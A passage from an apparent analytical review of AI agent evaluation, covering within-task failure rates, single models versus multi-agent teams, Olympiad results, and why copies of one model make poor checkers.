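Here, s sets the overall length scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given half-life, a lower k greatly shortens the tasks an agent can do with high reliability. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of almost nine minutes if k is 1, but only on tasks of about half a minute if k is 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's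 and gives a task length for 99% success that is 20 times longer, so nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that the apparent fall in the failure rate may come from mixing easier and harder tasks. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent's average success rate is then 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 41% success rate at four hours would imply 17% at eight. The failure rate appears to fall only because most of the longer tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

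There is good reason to think that tasks of the same length differ. Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that in METR's data, a model's repeated runs of a task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Zhao used such repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, passing a four-hour task twice is as hard as passing an eight-hour task of the same kind once. The share of four-hour tasks that an agent passes in both attempts should therefore equal its success rate on eight-hour tasks. In the example above, both figures are 29%. The first figure should be lower than the second if the failure rate falls during a task, and higher if it rises.

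In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. In the older data release, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, five leading models allowed this comparison, and three of them gave the same result. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising rate.

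The conclusion also assumes that an eight-hour task differs from a four-hour task only in length, and METR's data cannot test this. Longer tasks may instead contain harder problems, in which case the agent would fail more often without becoming less reliable as it worked. Researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell the difference.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older or smaller models on simple artificial tasks of different lengths. In one task, the agent follows a chain of links, each visible only after it inspects the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-step chains. If its failure rate per step were constant, it would succeed on 76% of 16-step chains, but it succeeded on only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B each succeeded on 67% of eight-step chains, which predicts 45% for 16 steps, but they scored 27% and 0% respectively.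 The success rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so there were probably only about 15 attempts at each length, but chance is unlikely to explain drops as large as Qwen's and Llama's.

A constant failure rate described the results best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but Mittal compared it only with a straight line and a sudden cliff, not with a gradually rising rate. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and reads this as a rising failure rate. That inference is weaker because the agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. Even with a constant failure rate, accuracy would fall during a run as more of the runs went wrong.

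Under these models, success on short tasks is a poor basis for forecasting success on long ones, and even the direction of the error is uncertain. Multiplying success rates will predict too much success if the failure rate rises as a task goes on, and too little if tasks vary widely in difficulty.

### Steps that are not on the list

Multiplying the scores on each step also fails to predict success on the whole task when the list of steps leaves out something the task requires. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on tasks that require memory, such as pressing a button a set number of times or wiping every part of a window once. A robot that kept written notes completed 85.7% of subtasks and 81.3% of tasks. A similar robot that stored images instead completed 72.9% of subtasks but only 29.3% of tasks. The subtask score did not measure whether the robot acted in the right order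 or stopped when it had finished, and the second robot often did not stop. For example, a robot that should press the button three times but presses it a fourth time fails the task even though it completed every subtask.

An evaluator can fix that test by adding "stop" to the list, but in research the missing part is harder to write down. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented computers for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

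The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. An evaluator checking a list of engineering steps would have recorded success on nearly all of them.

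The agents went wrong in choosing what to do. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their money unspent. These decisions depend on what the agent has already found, so an evaluator cannot easily turn them into a separate test with a correct answer.

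Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI system had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not yet reported results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

Testing judgement separately might not have predicted the result either. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research. The reviewer might therefore have scored well on a separate test of reviewing, even though its reviews made little difference to the final papers. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot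 tell whether the reviewer recognises weak research or would have rejected any paper.

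## Whether one model can fill roles once given to several agents

Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a whole research project. A designer in 2023 would probably have divided it among several agents, and evidence at the time supported this. Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with some of its roles removed and rated the programs it wrote from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). The engineer agent alone scored 1.0. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the number of manual corrections from 10 to 2.5, but increased the cost by about half.

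### Old team designs on a newer model

Gao and colleagues compared the results of running team designs on Gemini 2.0 Flash with scores from earlier papers that used older OpenAI models.

| Test | Older model, one agent | Older model, team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
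| GSM8K (school maths) | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The gain from using a team fell from 20.7 to 3.0 points on HumanEval, from 16.0 to 1.2 on MBPP, and from 8 to 0.8 on GSM8K. (The paper prints the older HumanEval gain as 10.7, which does not match its own scores.) Some of this drop was inevitable, since a single agent that scores 90.2% leaves less than ten points to gain. But the teams also removed a smaller share of the single agent's failures, down from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 33% to 6% on MBPP.

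The HumanEval row has other problems. Hong and colleagues report 87.7% as MetaGPT's score on MBPP and 85.9% as its score on HumanEval. The 67.0% for one agent is OpenAI's published figure for GPT-4. When Hong and colleagues measured GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from its reply. The original gain may therefore have been as small as five points.

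The newer pair of scores seems to belong to a different design, Self-Collaboration, in which an analyst agent advises a coder. Before running it, Gao and colleagues rewrote the prompts because they could not reproduce the original gain, and dropped the tester because it contributed little. Self-Collaboration solved seven problems that the single agent missed but failed two that the single agent solved, a difference that could easily be chance. When they ran MetaGPT itself on GPT-4o, it solved 130 of the 164 problems, while a single agent solved 152. The corrected comparison therefore supports their conclusion better than the printed one does, because MetaGPT went from a modest gain to a clear loss.

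Self-Collaboration used a team of agents to raise GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 65 problems to 122, but some of that gain may have come from better formatting. Hong and colleagues had found that an older version of GPT-3.5 went from 36% to 58% when they simply told it to reply only with code and to write out the full function.

HumanEval problems are short, so they are a weak test of whether one model can replace a software company made up of agents. Gao and colleagues also compared systems on 30 small programs, mostly games, with people judging the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone succeeded on 24, MetaGPT on 11 and ChatDev on 10. However, the MetaGPT and ChatDev programs came from an existing collection, and GPT-4o wrote at least some of them. The comparison shows that one newer model can beat a team built on an older one, but it doesn't test whether a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents would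 have succeeded on more than 24.

### How a team loses to one agent

The most important of the three causes Gao and colleagues give is that one agent usually has the hardest job, and the team can do no better than that agent. In about 80% of cases the team and the single agent both succeeded or both failed, as one would expect if the other roles add little when the coder can write the program and cannot fix it when the coder can't. The researchers also upgraded one agent at a time in a group of three that ran on different models. Upgrading the agent they had identified as critical raised the score on hard maths problems from 15.0% to 23.3%, while upgrading either of the others raised it only to 18.3%.

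Another cause is that the agent doing the main work gets too much advice. In some coding tasks, the other agents listed so many unlikely inputs to guard against that the coder produced a worse program. When the researchers cut the analyst's messages short, they found that only about the first quarter of the text helped.

Information also gets lost between agents. In one maths debate, a solver found the right answer, 55, but the agent that summarised the round reported only that the solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same solver no longer had its earlier work and answered 28. A single agent with one continuous record would still have had the solution.

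Gao and colleagues found the second and third causes mainly by reading individual cases, so it isn't clear how often each one operates.

The exception was AIME, a hard American school contest and the most difficult maths set in the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 15 of 60 problems (25.0%) as a single agent and 23 (38.3%) as a team, including all 15 that the single agent had solved. But the team had little specialisation, because its three solvers did the same job and debated, with a summariser between rounds. It also used about 20 times as many tokens as the single agent, so only a comparison at equal token budgets could show whether the debate itself helped. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap narrowed to two problems, with 53 solved by the single agent and 55 by the team.

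On 1,000 data-science problems, the single agent solved 62.9% and the team solved 62.3%, but at least one of the two solved 71.2%. The team may have abilities that the single agent lacks, but two runs of the same agent would also solve somewhat different problems. To judge whether testing both is worthwhile, an evaluator would need to compare the 71.2% with the share solved by at least one of two single-agent runs.

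### When one model can reproduce a team exactly

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Amazon and other institutions, also gives a theoretical reason to expect one model to match many teams. It proves that, under certain conditions, a single model can reproduce a team whose agents all use the same underlying model.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it works only from the text it receives. Two agents built on the same model therefore differ only in their text and tools. If one model receives the architect's instructions and then the engineer's, each with the history that the separate agent would have received, it will produce any given reply with the same probability as two separate agents would.

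In symbols, let b be the model, hₜ₋₁ the history before step t, and p the instructions for whichever role acts next. The reply mₜ follows the distribution

b(mₜ | p, hₜ₋₁)

in both arrangements. They start from the same task, so the first reply has the same distribution in both. The same is then true of the history after one step, and so of the second reply, and so on to the end of the transcript.

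The proof has three stated conditions. A tool must always have the same effect given the same input. The choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. Either the model must pick its words by a fixed rule, or both arrangements must use the same random numbers.

The proof doesn't cover a team of different models, because b then changes from step to step. Telling a language model to act as a protein-structure program does not give it that program's outputs. The paper stresses the practical obstacle that different models can't share stored computation, but the more basic problem is that the equality above no longer holds.

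The set-up also assumes that every agent reads the whole history, and this assumption matters as much as the listed conditions. Each of MetaGPT's agents reads only the documents relevant to its role. To reproduce such a team exactly, the single model would need text hidden from it whenever it changed roles, and it would then hardly differ from several agents. The single agent in the experiments kept the whole conversation, so the experiments test a looser claim than the theorem.

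The researchers used GPT-4o mini and two methods that design a team of agents automatically, the existing AFlow and their own OneFlow, which favours fewer agents with longer instructions. They ran each design first as a team and then as one agent that took the roles in turn. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Plain prompt | AFlow team | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow team | OneFlow, one agent |
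|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (contest maths) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With OneFlow's designs, the single agent matched or slightly outperformed the team on every test. With AFlow's designs, it scored about one point lower than the team on average and 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA gap is larger than variation between runs can explain, so the single agent did not reproduce the team's work exactly. The extra history can also help. On the small open-weight model Qwen-3 8B, a single agent running AFlow's design scored 90.5% on HumanEval, compared with 86.8% for the team.

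The single agent in these tests follows a sequence of instructions that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, refined over 20 rounds of trial and error. Comparing the plain prompt with the other columns shows that this often helped a good deal. Dividing the work into steps can therefore help even when dividing it among agents does not. The benefit of separate steps can also be overrated. On DROP, just telling the model to reason step by step raised the score from 66.2% to 78.9%. An evaluator who tests one model without such prompting may wrongly credit the team with abilities the model already has.

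One agent can also be cheaper, because a model can store its work on text it has already read and process only what is new. Suppose each of five steps adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Five agents that each read the whole record process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens. One agent that reuses its stored work processes 5,000. On HotpotQA, the estimated cost of AFlow's design fell from $1.44 to $0.53 with one agent. But these are estimates of ideal savings. When the researchers measured running times on Qwen-3 8B with real storage, one agent took about as long as several.

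The paper's one experiment with a mixed team combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team scored 85.5% on DROP, better than any of the GPT-4o mini systems but below the 87.5% of an all-Haiku team. It did not beat the best single-model design by more than half a point on any test. This is weak evidence against mixed teams in general, because the experiment covers only one automatic design and two general language models with similar skills. A pairing of a language model with a robot controller or a protein model might do far better.

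### Turning agents into skills

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, put a whole team of agents into one model call. Each agent became a "skill", with a short description, instructions for carrying it out and, if necessary, a tool. Li replaced a maths team of a decomposer, a solver and a verifier with one prompt instructing the model to write a section for each job.

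Li tested three such conversions with GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on GSM8K, rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA, and stayed at 100% on HumanEval. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. The HumanEval result means little, because Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it solved the problem. All the scores are even numbers, so each test may have had only about 50 problems, and the other differences would then be only one or two problems.

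Li's conditions for converting a team into one agent resemble those of the proof. The agents must be able to work in sequence, share all their history and use the same model. A pipeline or a writer with a critic can therefore become one agent, but debates, groups that sample answers independently and agents with private information cannot. The team that did best in Gao and colleagues' study, on AIME, was a debate. Running one model several times in separate conversations would restore the agents' independence, but it would use the tokens that the conversion was meant to save.

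The other limit is the number of skills. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked them to pick the right one for a task. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Leaving out the effect of similar skills, the curve Li fitted is

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ determines how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o mini, κ was about 92 and γ about 1.7, which gives roughly 90% accuracy with 20 skills, 72% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but those numbers look more like a steady decline than a sudden collapse.

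Much of the drop in accuracy came from skills with similar descriptions. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when Li used ten pairs of similar skills, such as adding numbers and averaging them. Sorting the skills into groups, so that the model first picks a group and then a skill, reduced the problem in early tests.

This does not favour teams, because a team with 200 specialists also has to decide which of them should act. HuggingGPT's controller had the same problem in 2023, when it could not take in its full list of models. Li's models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle larger libraries. The limit hardly matters for the teams of three to five agents discussed so far.

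### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad shows this change on one demanding task. Contestants have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and must write full proofs.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system built for mathematics, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) recounts that people had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. Reading the questions, finding proofs and checking them were separate jobs because the language models of the time did not read the questions reliably enough.

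A year later, one general model did the reading, reasoning and writing. Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) and Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Both worked from the ordinary wording of the problems. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and that the method was not specific to the task. Willison also reports that OpenAI declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean because it was concentrating on general reasoning in natural language.

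In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), announced perfect scores at a top maths contest. Xiaohongshu said no language model had achieved this before under the contest's official judging, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

The 2026 result complicates the apparent shift over the three years from specialised systems to a single model. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from a special branch of its model inside a purpose-built scaffold, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The version the company published is a different system. OpenAI's 35 points in 2025 are therefore the clearest evidence for one model working alone, while Xiaohongshu's score is better evidence for a model combined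 with tools. Not every general model can reach such scores. In Cline's results for the 2026 problems, GLM 5.2 scored 21 points and a small Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median human contestant.

### What is left for specialised tools

AlphaProof's example weakens one argument for specialised tools, which is that a general model cannot do the step. In 2024, an evaluator who tested only general models would have missed what AI could do at the Olympiad. By the following summer, an evaluator could find a gold-medal performance by testing one general model.

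Efficiency is a better argument for specialised systems. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths* (2026) reports that TongGeometry, a specialised system for Olympiad geometry, took less than half as long as its American competitors and needed simpler hardware, according to its developers. Someone with thousands of geometry problems may prefer such a tool even if a general model can solve them all. But an evaluator who asks only whether a general model can solve the problems will learn little from these savings.

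The strongest remaining argument for a separate checker is that a model that has overlooked a gap in a proof may overlook it again when it reviews its own work. For this reason, mathematicians and AI companies still use Lean to verify proofs that a model has written. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, but it can't check whether the Lean statement matches the original problem, so a careful reader still has to do that.

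A reliable checker can also raise what the whole system achieves. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 10% of its attempts and cannot tell its good proofs from its bad ones. If it submits one attempt, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it makes 20 independent attempts and a checker picks out any that are correct, it succeeds

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of the time. The checker has proved nothing itself, but an evaluator who left it out would greatly underestimate the system. How much it helps depends on the task. In the library study, a program could confirm the arithmetic but would not know whether the model had used the corrected records, so 20 attempts might produce 20 tidy figures and no way to choose between them.

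## Whether teams of agents win by specialising or by using more computation

A proof checker raises a model's success rate by checking its proofs and allowing more attempts, without making the model better at mathematics. A team of agents often has extra attempts and checking too, so it can beat a single agent on a task that needs no specialists.

A team of agents may outperform a single agent because it uses more computation, works on several parts of the task at once, has one agent check another's work, or includes a member that is better at some step. Only the last advantage supports the assumption that the task needs specialised models. An evaluator could give the other three to one general model by raising its token budget, running copies of it in parallel and having one copy review the others' work.

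An evaluator can separate the advantages by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a general agent reproduces the library figure in 20% of attempts and a team of five does so in 70%. Given the team's token budget, the single agent reaches 45%. When the evaluator divides that budget among five copies of the general model, one of which checks the others, they reach 55%. Replacing one copy with a model trained to clean tables raises the rate to 70%. Of the team's 50-point lead, 25 points come from computation, 10 from dividing and checking the work, and 15 from the specialist. Few published comparisons include all of these steps.

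### What a message between agents can hold

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues that a single agent should do at least as well as a team when both have the same amount of computation. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that the agents in a team pass on. The agents write M from C, so M can be informative about the answer only through C. The theorem then says

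I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Rewriting C as a message can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The next step concerns error rates. Take any rule for answering from M. A system that has C could write the same message to itself and apply the same rule, and it would then make the same errors. It might also find a better rule that uses details missing from the message. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than the lowest with M:

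Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

Suppose a search agent in the library study passes on the records but, one time in three, omits which release they come from. The next agent has to guess between the two releases and is right half the time, so overall it uses the correct release in about 83% of attempts (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2). A single agent that has seen the download page could be right every time.

The inequality compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, so it applies to real systems only if the single agent uses its context perfectly, and language models overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams will catch up as a single agent's use of its context gets worse.

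The argument also leaves out the computation needed to use information. A large number determines its own prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information in this sense, but it is useful to an agent that can't factor the number. A specialist may help in the same way. An agent that fetches a new document, or a model that has learned different facts, also adds information that was not in C. The inequality is therefore a good argument against splitting one general model into several roles, but a weak one against adding a different model or tool.

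### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue that require linking several facts. They used models from three families: Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 in its Flash and Pro sizes. Each system had a limit on thinking tokens, which cover its intermediate reasoning but not the prompt or final answer. The members of a team shared one limit.

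There were five team designs. In the first, a planner divided the question into steps for a sequence of agents. In the second, agents worked on separate subtasks in parallel. In the third, agents had assigned roles such as solver and sceptic, and in the fourth, they debated. In the fifth, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both question sets.

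| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (roles) |

With 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. The single agent led from 500 tokens upwards, but its lead shrank from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to almost nothing at 10,000.

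The systems did not have to use their whole allowance. On FRAMES with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,307 on average, while a team whose members answered independently used 5,571. Both scored 26.3%, so the single agent was much more efficient, but the test can't show how it would have scored if it had kept thinking.

The result also doesn't hold for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, debate beat the standard single agent on MuSiQue at every limit, and by 45.8% to 42.8% at the highest. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation. The limit is only a guide for Gemini models, and a single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of it, while a team's several calls produced more. Prompting the single agent to start by weighing several interpretations raised its score to 43.6%.

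Tran and Kiela also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a single agent with its step-by-step team on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes helped it reach the right answer and sometimes led it away from the question. In 23 cases it found the right answer and then submitted a different one.

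To test the condition about context, the researchers damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it gave an answer. When they masked 30% of the words or replaced them with random ones, the single agent did better than the step-by-step team. At 70%, the team did better. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead. These results support the prediction that teams can gain when a single agent loses track of its context, but a long real task would rarely damage an agent's record in this way, so the 70% figure is of little help in deciding when to use a team.

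### Tasks that need far more text

An obvious objection is that 10,000 tokens is very little, since AISI allowed up to 100 million for one simulated attack. An agent is least likely to use its context perfectly on a task that long, because it has to cope with a huge record of its own work.

Tran and Kiela partly address this by testing several versions of Gemini on MuSiQue without the token limit. The single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the step-by-step team. But MuSiQue's questions are still short tasks without the limit, and the step-by-step team had the lowest average of the five designs at 10,000 tokens.

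*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from longer runs. Its test framework, BenchAgent, compared six team designs with a single-agent system, using the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring for all of them. The single-agent system could hand web research to a search helper, so it was not strictly one agent on tasks with web access. On ten collections of shorter problems, the single-agent system averaged 76.7%. Five of the teams scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower, including one that used more than four times as many tokens.

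The sixth team, EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, scored 79.7% with 27% more tokens. The June version of *Do More Agents Help?* could not distinguish EvoAgent's result from chance. The revised paper repeats the test three times and finds a lead of about 3 points each time. About two-thirds of the extra correct answers come from one collection of reasoning puzzles, and without it the lead would be about 1.2 points. EvoAgent also scored 12 points lower on a hard maths contest.

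The longer runs used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve searching the web and reading files.

| System, all using GPT-4.1 | Tasks solved | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62 | 460,000 |
| Jarvis | 77 | 332,000 |
| ChatEval | 63 | 1,887,000 |
| EvoAgent | 60 | 1,574,000 |

These totals count all the text a system read or wrote, so they are not directly comparable with Tran and Kiela's limits, but the runs were clearly much longer. More computation helps only if the system uses it well. ChatEval used four times as many tokens as the single agent but solved only one more task.

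Jarvis is the most interesting case because it beat the single agent while using fewer tokens. It follows HuggingGPT's design, but in this test it used GPT-4.1 for every role. Its lead therefore can't come from more computation or from specialised models. The lead may come from the controller's planning, or from chance, since this was one run. When Fu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, Jarvis solved 26.1% of the tasks and the single agent 30.9%.

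Anthropic described its research system, a prominent example of a team of general agents, in June 2025. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite Anthropic's figure of 15 times more tokens for such systems, and Tran and Kiela report that the company attributes much of the apparent advantage of teams to extra computation. Anthropic charges customers by the token and so profits when they run large teams, which makes its explanation more believable than if it had credited the teamwork.

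### When parallel work raises the score

Working in parallel mainly saves time. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and there are s agents, Amdahl's law from computer science limits the speed-up to

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20% can. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this with up to five copies of one model on programming jobs of 20 subtasks each. When 18 of the subtasks were independent, the teams were about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, which is below the theoretical maximum. When 16 of them depended on one another, the teams gained almost no speed.

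Faster work doesn't by itself make the result more accurate. A single agent can search three archives one after another, unless it reaches a deadline, runs out of turns or fills its context window. When a team scores higher on work that divides easily, the evaluator should check whether a limit stopped the single agent early.

Google's large comparison of team designs raises this problem. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) announced the comparison in January, with 180 combinations of model, design and task. The revised paper has 260 combinations and six test sets. The main experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent (the agents never communicate), centralised (a coordinator directs the others), decentralised (the agents debate) and hybrid (the agents have a coordinator and also message each other directly). All members of a team used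 the same model, so none of the differences came from specialised models.

The teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent averaged 34.9% and a centralised team 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. Independent teams gained 57% without any step that compared or corrected the agents' answers, so most of the gain did not depend on checking.

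In PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent averaged 56.8%, and the teams scored 39 to 70% lower in relative terms. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Over all six test sets, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

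Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal computation, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Their other figures make this doubtful. The settings allowed a single agent 10 turns and a centralised team up to 45 (three agents taking three turns each in up to five rounds). In practice, the centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2, and the teams had about a third as many successes per token. The gain in financial analysis may therefore come partly from more computation. Giving the single agent 45 turns would help settle whether it does.

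The paper also tries to predict performance from properties of the model, the task and the team. In January, Kim and Liu reported an R², the share of the variation in performance that the predictions account for, of 0.513. With six test sets, R² on results not used in the fitting fell to 0.373, or 0.413 with a different measure of the models' ability. A simpler version that uses only general ability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of teamwork add very little.

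The predictive model is better at ranking designs. It picked the best one for 87% of held-back combinations, although those combinations came from the same test sets. For three newer models tested on web research, it wrongly predicted in every case that hybrid teams would do best.

The study's most reliable pattern is that teams help less when the single agent is already good. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to lower the score, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that gains shrink with stronger models. The pattern depends on the task as much as on the model. For example, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 36% of the web research tasks alone and 50% with the best of four team designs.

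Kim and Liu conclude from these results that better models will increase the need for multi-agent systems. Google sells both models and software for building agents, and an average effect of about zero is weak support for such a general claim.

### Checking by agents that make the same mistakes

The Google study's best-known figures are about checking. Kim and Liu wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. According to the paper, these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agents already failed at 53% of the tasks.

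The effect on final results was much smaller. Independent teams failed at 63% of the tasks, 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and centralised teams failed at about the same rate as single agents. Adding the amplification figures to a predictive model that already included the other measures did not significantly improve it. A coordinator seems better than no coordination, but the advantage is much smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4.

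Checking can also make answers worse. Fu and colleagues compared an early answer by one agent with the team's final answer on 371 school maths problems from one ChatEval run. In the later discussion, the agents corrected six wrong answers and changed 36 right ones to wrong ones.

Copies of one model make poor checkers because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for correlated measurements says that n agents are worth only

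n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten agents are worth about 1.2, and no number of agents is worth more than 1.25.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a ceiling of this kind in debates among up to 30 agents. On a set of hard science questions, a team was worth at most 1.24 agents when all its members came from one model family, and at most 1.80 when it mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. Mixing families helps, but running 30 agents for the value of fewer than two is still an inefficient way to check an answer.

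Copies also repeat each other's ideas. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Encheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same prompts and found that the single agent produced more varied ideas. It could see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, while agents working in parallel often converged on the same ones.

A mixed team can therefore be better at checking even if none of its members is a specialist. Two equally good general models from different companies would be enough, as long as they make mistakes on different questions.

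### Teams of different models

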